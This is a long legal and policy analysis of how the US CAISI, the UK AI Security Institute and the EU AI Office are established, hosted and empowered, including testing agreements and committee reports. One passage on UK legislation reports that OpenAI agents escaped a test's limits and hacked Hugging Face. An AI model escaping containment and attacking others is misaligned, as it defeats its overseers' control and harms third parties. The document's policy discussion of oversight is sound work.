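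Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult groups ranging from religious organisations to AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). This consultation takes no testing away from CAISI, but the officials named in these reports all work outside the Commerce Department, so the announcement put another group between CAISI and the president.

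In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) covered a request that CAISI's officials report informally to a White House office. This may have been the easiest change to make, since it needed no legal instrument and did not alter the organisation chart.

### How cheap the changes were

| Change | What it took | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Institute created, November 2023 | Commerce Department decision | Another departmental decision |
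| New name and priorities, June 2025 | Statement by the Commerce Secretary | Another statement |
| New testing agreements, May 2026 | Consent of each company | Withdrawal by either side |
| Early-access framework, June to August 2026 | Executive order and talks with developers | A new order, or refusal by developers |
| Restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Letter under export-control law | A further decision by the department, or a court ruling |
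| "Super intelligence" in official use, September 2026 | Executive order | A new order |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Presidential announcement | Another announcement |
| Informal reporting to the White House, by November 2026 | A request to officials | Withdrawal of the request |

None of these changes required a vote in Congress, and most needed only one official's agreement. The first premise therefore holds almost completely for the centre's task and its place in government. Legally, it also holds for the centre's existence, because Lutnick could have closed the institute in June 2025 with the same kind of statement he used to rename it.

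But closing the centre would also have deprived the government of its working relationships with developers and a team that could test unreleased models. Companies wanted the centre to stay, too. When the centre signed the May 2026 agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called it the "right institutional home" for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited its survival in 2025 to support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson's group campaigns for the centre, so his account is a sympathetic one, but Kratsios's support for writing the centre into law is consistent with it.

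The administration probably kept the centre because it could use the staff for its own aims, such as assessing Chinese models and giving companies one place to go for testing. Inertia is a weaker explanation, because Lutnick gave the centre a new name and new priorities. The centre is therefore protected only while it stays useful to the people in charge. If the NSA's classified tests come to meet the White House's needs, the case for keeping CAISI will weaken, and a Commerce Secretary will still be able to close it without asking Congress.

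## The host's statute: what NIST's founding law gives and withholds

No statute names CAISI, but its staff can lawfully sign agreements, test models and publish guidance because they do so as part of NIST. Congress has given NIST a list of functions, and NIST's director can assign any of that work to a unit inside the agency. Such a unit can do only what its host agency may do.

### The provisions CAISI relies on

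Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Section 271 of title 15 of the U.S. Code lists the agency's purposes. Most concern measurement and the competitiveness of American industry, but public safety is also included.

Section 272 in the U.S. Code, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), places NIST inside the Commerce Department. It authorises the Commerce Secretary, "acting through the Director", to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to achieve NIST's purposes. It lists 13 functions and 32 activities, the last of which covers any similar activity the director considers appropriate. A secretary can easily fit an AI testing unit into a list this broad.

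The section also gives NIST's work some protection against being moved to another part of the department. Until 2007 the Secretary could act through NIST's director or, where appropriate, through other officials, but Congress deleted the words allowing the second option. On a plain reading, NIST's functions now have to go through its director.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added an AI provision to the NIST Act, section 22A (section 278h-1 in the U.S. Code). Under it, NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI, and support work on reducing the risks of AI systems, making them trustworthy and testing them for bias. The provision also gave the director two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

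Much of the rest is optional. The director "may" support research on the safety of AI systems and on benchmarks for measuring it. A 2022 amendment also lets the director set up testbeds, controlled environments for studying how AI systems fail or how attackers exploit them. Under another 2022 provision, headed *Artificial intelligence* in the U.S. Code, the director "shall continue to support" the development of AI and carry out the 2020 act.

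All these duties fall on NIST or its director, and they are hard to enforce. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it pursues a general goal. A duty to "advance" guidelines is closer to a general goal. If NIST published one thin guideline a year, a court would probably not intervene.

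### Tracing four activities to the law

The table traces four of CAISI's activities to the provisions that best support them.

| Activity | Best legal support | Duty or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model under a voluntary agreement | Section 272(b)(4) on agreements and (b)(8) on testing methods; section 22A(g) on testbeds | Permission |
| Publishing guidance | Section 22A(a) on standards and guidelines; section 272(c)(27) on publishing data | Duty to advance guidelines; permission to publish data |
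| Evaluating a foreign model | Section 272(b)(11) on technical advice and (c)(14) on computer security | Permission |
| Hiring specialists | Section 275 on technical experts; section 272(c)(7) on research associates from industry | Permission |

Publishing guidance has the firmest legal basis. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help that an AI model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Section 22A clearly covers guidance on how to measure it. But the duty belongs to NIST as a whole, so another of its laboratories could write the next document.

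The legal support for testing a particular company's model is less direct. Section 272 lets NIST develop "methods for testing" equipment and systems, which is not quite the same as testing one product to see whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. NIST can reasonably reply that developing a good test requires trying it on real models, and that the section's broad wording covers the rest. Such testing is therefore probably lawful, but no law requires NIST to do it or a developer to take part.

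The centre's work on foreign models has the weakest basis in NIST's statute. The only item in section 272 about technology abroad lets NIST "cooperate with foreign scientific and technical institutions" to understand developments in other countries. This wording suits exchanges of researchers better than searches for backdoors in a rival's software. For those searches, NIST has to rely on its general functions of advising the government on technical problems and studying computer security. Getting access to the models is easier, because the centre can download any model whose developer has published the weights, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

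The NIST Act has a section on hiring critical technical experts, but that power belongs to the whole agency. CAISI has no reserved posts, so it competes with NIST's other laboratories for these hires. NIST can also accept research associates from industry, but an evaluator on loan from an AI company would have a conflict of interest when testing that company's models.

The law therefore gives the most support to the part of CAISI's work that other NIST staff could most easily take over. NIST could stop testing unreleased models and still meet every duty in section 22A.

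### How research agreements with companies work

Sections 272 and 22A both let NIST enter cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a 1986 law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project, but cannot pay its partner. The partner can contribute the same things, plus money. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions. The laboratory must protect the partner's trade secrets, and it can keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work confidential for up to five years.

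The centre has had such an agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose chemistry because it matters to national security. Scale contributed its experience in building tests, and the government its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring experts together.

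The questions concern knowledge that could serve both good and bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models generally got half right, and the best got about 67%. They still answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale withheld the test data so that developers could not train their models on it.

The project took 20 months to produce a benchmark, and the centre changed its name twice in that time. The agreement could continue because the power to make it belongs to NIST rather than the centre. This borrowed authority benefits a company because its legal partner is an agency that Congress established, even if the unit doing the work is temporary.

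Agreements to test unreleased models are more delicate, because the developer gives the government access to its most valuable product. NIST (2024) announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They were memorandums of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. A developer that signs one gets expert testing, including for national security risks it may be poorly placed to judge alone. But officials may find something embarrassing or use the results against it.

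The NIST Act only partly addresses that second risk. Section 272 bars government agencies from regulating a company with information that the company shared with NIST for one programme, on cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids. The bar does not cover AI testing in general. CAISI can promise confidentiality in an agreement, but it has no law of its own that stops another agency from using what it learns. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would add such a protection for developers that share information with the centre.

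### How NIST's character shapes the centre

NIST mostly works by persuasion. In section 22A, Congress ordered a risk framework that had to be voluntary and could not require anyone to use a particular product. NIST's power to make regulations mainly concerns its own operations, such as charging fees and checking measurement standards. When it wants companies to change how they work, it usually invites them to help write a standard and hopes they will adopt it.

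Under a 2002 act, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, NIST's teams can enter the site of a serious building failure, inspect records and subpoena evidence. CAISI has no similar powers after an AI accident. Such powers are unusual for NIST, but the 2002 act shows that Congress can grant them without turning the agency into a general regulator.

Other parts of NIST also work on AI. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) presents CAISI as one of several major activities, alongside laboratory research and a consortium of more than 290 members. In July 2026 NIST introduced a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. By August it also had centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, according to NIST (2026). A secretary who wanted to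 close CAISI could point to these other programmes if critics complained that the work would stop.

### What the law leaves out

The NIST Act does not require NIST to keep CAISI open. Congress sometimes names a unit within the agency, and it gave a Fire Research Center its own section of the act. NIST no longer has a separate centre of that name, and a division of its Engineering Laboratory now does the fire research. Even a unit named in the act can therefore stop being a separate body while its work continues.

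CAISI's director has no protection either. The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent, but the department can choose, move or replace the head of CAISI without asking the Senate. No provision requires the post to exist, so the lack of a permanent director in late 2026 broke no law.

The centre also has no reserved budget. Section 22A authorised 64 million dollars for all of NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising to 93.7 million for 2025, but it gives no figure for later years. NIST's duties remain in force, but the section gives Congress no current target to judge CAISI's 10 million dollars against.

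The law also puts no limit on renaming or reorganising the centre, so CAISI's change of name in June 2025 needed no statute. By contrast, when Congress turned the National Bureau of Standards into NIST in 1988, it passed a statute that kept existing contracts, standards and delegations of authority in force until someone changed them. References to the old bureau in other laws became references to NIST.

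One provision does make it harder to weaken the centre quietly. NIST's director must keep two committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" about all of the agency's activities, including CAISI's. The committees can use this duty to demand an explanation for a cut or reorganisation, but not to stop it.

### The case for and against NIST as host

NIST's technical reputation is the main argument for keeping the centre there. With no general federal regulation of AI, companies often turn to NIST's guidelines for common terms and standards (Gross, 2025, *NIST’s AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*). Developers may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that cannot fine them. Because NIST normally publishes its methods, outside researchers can check them.

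Both parties accept NIST as the host. In February 2026 Todd Young, a Republican senator, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill that would authorise the centre at NIST. In June the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This agreement gives the centre some political protection that its legal basis does not provide.

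The centre's small size is harder to defend. In an endorsement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association praised NIST's international influence but said that AISI had ten times the staff and funding. The association wants Congress to strengthen the centre, so it has reason to stress the gap, but its funding figure is close to the Associated Press's estimate of eight to one. A different host would not automatically close the gap, because Congress or the department would still have to provide the money.

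NIST's limited security role is a more serious objection. Judging whether a model could help attack a power grid may require knowledge of secret weapons and methods, and the agencies that have this knowledge are largely outside the Commerce Department. The TRAINS taskforce gives CAISI access to some of their experts, but the June 2026 order still gave the NSA the job of deciding which models are dangerous enough to qualify for early government access. NIST's pace can also be a problem. The public has 90 days to comment on the November draft, three times as long as the government's early access to a covered model under the June order.

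Moving the centre to a security agency could weaken trust in its tests. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as part of a security standard. NIST dropped the method from its recommendations the following year, after heavy criticism from cryptographers. Companies and foreign governments might have similar doubts about AI tests run by an intelligence agency, especially if they could not see the methods.

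NIST is a good host for developing tests and persuading companies to use them, but a poor one for classified evaluations. CAISI can do both kinds of work only while the security agencies cooperate. The June House bill would keep the centre at NIST but let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make it a separate agency within the department.

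## The UK institute: a body that ministers can move

Unlike CAISI, AISI has never had a host with a founding law that lists the host's functions. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023 by announcing it, and AISI opened inside the department nine months later. In July 2026 Andy Burnham announced that he was breaking up the department, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, so the institute has lasted longer than the department that housed it.

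### How ministers create a body without an act

British ministers have many powers that no act of Parliament gives them. A few, such as making treaties, belong to the royal prerogative, the special powers that monarchs once used in person. Setting up a research team relies on more ordinary powers. Ministers act on behalf of the Crown, the legal name for the central state, which can hire people, sign contracts and pay for work much as a company can.

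Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, gave the best-known account of this idea in a 1945 memo. He wrote that a body created by statute can do only what its statute allows, whereas a minister can do anything the Crown can do unless a statute forbids it. Lawyers came to call this the Ram doctrine.

Critics of the Ram doctrine dislike its comparison of government with a private person, who can act on a whim. They argue that government exists to serve the public, so it should have to give a better reason for acting than that no law forbids it. In a 2008 case about the reorganisation of local councils, Lord Justice Carnwath suggested that ministers could use these ordinary powers only for governmental purposes, though the court did not need to settle the point. In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee went further, calling the "Ram doctrine" a misleading label because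 public law and human rights also limit ministers, and urging the government to stop using the term.

AISI is lawful on either view, because testing an AI model with the developer's consent is clearly a governmental purpose and takes away nobody's rights. The limits matter only when a developer refuses. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), a court held that a minister's warrant gave the king's messengers no right to search a writer's house and take his papers. Officials have needed specific legal authority for such searches and seizures ever since, and AISI has none. A minister could set it up in a day, but the powers used to do so do not allow it to make a company hand over a model.

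Moving a body is almost as easy. The Prime Minister decides which minister does what, a power that the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 leaves intact. The act mainly deals with functions that Parliament has given to a particular minister. The government transfers these by Order in Council, a legal instrument that the monarch approves on ministers' advice and that either House of Parliament can annul. Both Houses must first approve any order that formally dissolves a department, as they did for the Ministry of Agriculture in 2002.

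Governments can usually avoid that vote. Most modern acts give functions to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one, and all ministers with that title legally share one office. A Prime Minister can therefore move all of a department's work to other departments immediately and use an order later to settle property and contracts.

AISI had no functions from Parliament to transfer, unlike the Investment Security Unit, which was part of the same reorganisation. That unit examines company takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and Burnham moved it out of the Cabinet Office on the day he moved AISI in. When the unit moved into the Cabinet Office in 2023, the government needed an order to give the act's powers to a Cabinet Office minister. The act secured the unit's task and powers through both moves, but it did not fix which department hosted the unit. Parliament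 would have had to name the host in the act to do that.

### The Treasury's rule on lasting functions

One convention does push ministers towards legislation. In 1932 the Treasury agreed with the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that departments should not rely on the annual spending law alone to run costly, continuing functions, which should also be defined in an act. The Treasury's manual, *Managing Public Money*, still contains this rule. Exceptions to the rule include a department's own running costs, services that last no more than two years, and continuing services that cost no more than £1.75 million a year.

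The convention requires an act that covers the function, but the act need not name the body. AISI needs such cover because it passed its second anniversary in November 2025 and its budget is many times the limit. Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 gives the Secretary of State a general power to carry out or support scientific research, which is most of what AISI does. The convention is therefore a weak argument for an AISI act as long as AISI remains a research institute. It would become a strong one if ministers wanted the institute to approve models or supervise developers, although they would need an act for the compulsory powers anyway.

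A court also could not close AISI for breaching the convention, because it is an agreement and not a law. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, is responsible for following the convention and answers to the Public Accounts Committee for the department's spending, so a breach would probably lead to an uncomfortable hearing before the committee. A permanent secretary who thinks a programme breaks the rules can ask the minister for a written order to continue.

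Governments sometimes legislate quickly for a body they have already set up. The Office for Budget Responsibility began work in May 2010 without a statute and had one by March 2011. AISI has gone more than three years without one.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and by September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak launched its successor, the AI Safety Institute, in early November at the international summit at Bletchley Park, where several leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release.

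The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute and later narrowed its task. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle made both changes in one announcement, as Howard Lutnick did with the US institute four months later.

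Burnham's changes of 22 July 2026 were larger. The UK government's fact sheet describes a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector. Of DSIT's other work, science and innovation joined business and trade in one department, and online safety went to the culture department. In the same announcement, Burnham moved several units out of the Cabinet Office to make it smaller. His decision to move AISI in at the same time suggests that he saw it as a priority.

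Ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, according to the study of British executive agencies discussed above. AISI has so far been an exception. Burnham told MPs in November that the institute was "a global asset" and that Sunak deserved credit for founding it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A Labour Prime Minister's praise for a Conservative predecessor's creation gives the institute political protection that legislation could not, but that protection can disappear at the next election.

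### What the move changed in practice

The July fact sheet does not mention AISI's staff, budget or legal form. The move changed little legally for the staff, because civil servants work for the Crown and keep the same employer when they change department. AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November, four months after the move, and the page's footer still placed the institute in DSIT.

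Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote that letter. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so the leadership has some continuity across governments. The scientific leadership has changed more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October 2026 as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution. Nothing connects Irving's departure with the move, and an act would not have prevented him from leaving.

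The clearest change is who answers for the institute. On 13 October de Zoete appeared before MPs with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and a senior official from the business department, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet and holds posts in both departments. AISI has moved from a secretary of state responsible only for science and technology to a department that is closer to the Prime Minister but has a much wider range of work.

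This helps a small institute that wants its warnings heard, but it also puts AISI in the same department as the officials whose job is to spread AI through the civil service. If AISI found a serious flaw in a model that the government was installing, its findings would embarrass its own department. DSIT had a similar conflict because it promoted the AI industry, so the move has changed the problem more than it has created one. An act of Parliament could reduce the conflict by giving AISI a right to publish its findings. Publication currently depends on ministers and on AISI's agreements with developers.

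### The bill that did not come

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would come within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day.

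Under that plan, binding agreements would have secured AISI's access to models, which is the nearest thing it has to a power. Arm's-length status would have secured its existence and some independence, provided that the act itself created that status. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, has this kind of statutory protection. A 2022 act makes ARIA a separate legal person, and ministers cannot use their power under that act to dissolve it until ten years have passed.

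A body at arm's length from ministers can still be close to AI companies. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. The same conflict could arise at an arm's-length AISI, whose work concerns those companies. A statute would need a clause on conflicts of interest to address it.

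In early 2025 the government still seems to have planned to give AISI statutory status. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, says ministers promised this in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations by Clifford. But no bill appeared. In answers to Parliament during 2025, ministers instead stressed that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, for example in a hospital or a bank. This approach leaves little for a statutory AISI to do, because AISI studies models before anyone has put them to a particular use. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that work on a law about testing had lapsed.

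The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by October, according to Rough, and it does not put AISI on a statutory footing.

Pressure for a bill grew in the summer of 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Nine days later Narayan (2026), replying to another committee chair, promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

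Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, said officials had admitted at the hearing on 13 October that the government had still not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne was announcing the committee's inquiry and had reason to put the point sharply. But independent reporting by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, also found that the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

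### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but explains that the institute's work has had little to rely on beyond voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talented staff. Cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

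This weakness was already apparent in 2024. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that an earlier committee of MPs had found that some developers had not given the institute the access they agreed to at Bletchley Park, and that the committee had asked the next government to name any that had refused. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's whole way of working, which centres on early access to the best models, has come under threat. They otherwise praise the institute, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with drawing leading technical specialists into government for lower pay than companies offer.

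The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table adds what ministers could do about each under their ordinary powers and where they would need legislation.

| Gap | Possible without new legislation | Needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Publish thresholds as policy | Make them binding |
| Powers of access to models | Sign more voluntary agreements | Compel access |
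| Independent checks on safety claims | Let AISI check willing companies | Require all developers to accept checks |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Issue guidance | Enforce limits inside companies |
| Safety evidence before release | Ask for it | Forbid release without it |
| Incident reporting | Run a voluntary scheme | Make reporting compulsory |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Ask a company to wait | Order it to stop |
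| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | Advise developers on the risks | Set conditions on release |
| Liability and redress | Leave claims to existing law | Create new rights to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Offer a confidential contact | Widen legal protection from dismissal |

Nine of the ten gaps concern what the law requires of companies or gives to people they harm or employ. The other, on definitions, is about where society should draw the line. The list does not include AISI's lack of a statute, and an act that only established the institute would close almost none of the gaps. Closing the second gap by statute would change AISI's position even if the act didn't mention the institute.

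The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and to keep resourcing and refreshing its expertise. For developers, it wants legislation aimed at known risks and a statutory duty to prevent harm. It also calls for a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asks ministers for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together. The committee believes the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks to accept, and that research institutions should inform those decisions.

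That division of labour fits an institute that tests and a separate authority that decides. ControlAI would combine the two by making AISI itself the regulator. The people with the power to demand a model would then also know how to test it. But companies might show less to an institute that could punish them, which is one reason to keep a research body out of statute. ControlAI's plan also puts the new regulator under DSIT, a department that no longer exists. A separate regulator would avoid discouraging companies from sharing with AISI if it could require access to models and pass them to AISI for testing. But it would take longer to build, and the two bodies could disagree about what a test result meant.

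Either design would be limited by the fact that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the committee points out. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could release it elsewhere first or not sell it in Britain at all. If the US government told an American developer not to share a model abroad, a British statute requiring access would conflict with that order, and the company would probably obey the US government.

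### AISI's letter and the government's answer

Governments normally have two months to reply to a committee report, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global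 action* (2026).

Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might do the verification from inside the AI companies. Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, which is true of those on openness and verification. But Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the same themes, and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that he wanted international principles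 before a dedicated British law.

There is a case for that order, since most of the companies are foreign and a rule shared by several large economies would be harder to avoid. Burnham also said that leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. But an international agreement would not by itself give AISI a right to test anything in Britain. Parliament would have to legislate for that right, and without it the experts Burnham wants inside the companies would be there only with the companies' permission.

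The letter is good evidence that AISI benefits from its present position. Two officials wrote to the Prime Minister on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon the letter was public (AI Security Institute, 2026) and the government had made its warning the starting point for policy. Few arm's-length bodies could expect such a quick hearing. But Burnham chose to publish the letter. No act requires AISI to report to Parliament, so a Prime Minister who disliked its next warning could keep it private and move the institute again.

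## The EU AI Office: powers written into the AI Act

The European Commission could move the EU AI Office to another of its departments almost as easily as Andy Burnham moved AISI. But it could not by itself remove the Office's powers over AI companies, because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

### Two legal acts

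Negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The Commission adopted the decision creating the Office 47 days later so that preparations could start before the Act became law. In the preamble, it noted that it might revise the decision once the Act was in place.

The decision made the Office subject to the yearly management plan of its host department, DG CONNECT, which supplied officials from its own staff. According to a footnote, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a status that bodies such as the EU's Publications Office have.

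Under the decision, the Office investigates possible breaches of the AI Act and develops tests for very large models, but it must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help the EU economy compete.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It relies on the January 2024 decision that established the AI Office rather than establishing the Office again. Article 3(47), reprinted in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the Act and supervise AI, as provided for in that decision. Under the same article, any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states to make the Office's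 work easier.

The Act mentions the AI Office many times but does not establish it as a separate body. Legally, the name refers to a function of the Commission.

### Who holds each power

The Act has different rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and companies can build it into products such as chatbots, which the Act calls AI systems. The Commission supervises the makers of all general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

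| Provision | Who acts, in the Act's wording | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 75 to 75d | AI Office | Supervise certain AI systems, inspect premises, order access, impose fines |
| Article 89 | AI Office | Monitor model makers; receive complaints from companies that build on their models |
| Article 90 | Scientific panel of independent experts | Alert the Office to a suspected systemic risk |
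| Article 91 | Commission | Request documents and information |
| Article 92 | AI Office, with the Commission requesting access | Evaluate a model, including through its source code |
| Article 93 | Commission | Request fixes, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Article 94 | Model makers | Use procedural rights, such as a hearing before a decision |
| Article 101 | Commission | Fine a model maker up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

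If the Office suspects that a developer has not properly assessed the risks of its newest model, it can begin with informal talks, after which the Commission can request documents. If the documents do not settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

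The Act calls these steps requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of the company's yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

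Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American developer can avoid the rules by staying out of that market, but it would lose far more customers than it would by staying out of Britain.

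The Office's staff do much of the work at each stage, but under the January 2024 decision they only help prepare formal decisions for the Commission. The Office's head cannot personally fine a company.

### What Article 88 protects

*Article 88*, as published by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules for model makers. The Commission "shall entrust the implementation of these tasks to the AI Office", but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission".

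Because the Commission's powers are "exclusive", national regulators cannot take over a case, even if a government such as Ireland's or France's dislikes how the Commission has treated a developer. They can only ask the Commission to act.

The clause on organisation removes most of the protection that the word "shall" seems to give the Office. A strict reading would require the Commission always to keep a recognisable AI Office and give it this work, while on a looser reading any part of the Commission that does the work is the AI Office, since the Act defines the Office as a function. A court would probably prefer the looser reading, because otherwise the clause on organisation would have little purpose.

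The Act therefore entrenches the Office's task and powers. The Commission cannot lawfully decide that nobody will supervise model makers, or give a trade association the power to fine them. If the Commission stopped enforcing the rules altogether, Parliament or a member state could take it to the Court of Justice for failing to act. The Court would still leave the Commission wide discretion over which companies to investigate.

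The Office's existence as a separate unit has much weaker protection, and its place in government has almost none. The Commission can move the Office out of DG CONNECT, merge it with another directorate or give its staff other work. It can also replace the Office's head, an ordinary Commission official for whom the Act sets no fixed term.

Suppose a future Commission wants softer enforcement, so it splits the AI Office in two. It moves the staff who promote AI to the department for industry and gives the safety work to a small team in the department that handles consumer complaints. That team keeps the name "AI Office" and every power in the Act. A developer could not use the reorganisation to escape a fine, because the power to fine belongs to the Commission, as it did before. But developers would soon notice if the team lacked the engineers to evaluate a model.

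### What separate legal status would add

Unlike the AI Office, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a separate legal person under a 2019 regulation. It also has its own management board, with one member from each member state and two from the Commission. The board appoints the executive director for five years from candidates the Commission proposes, and the Commission cannot dismiss the director without the board's agreement.

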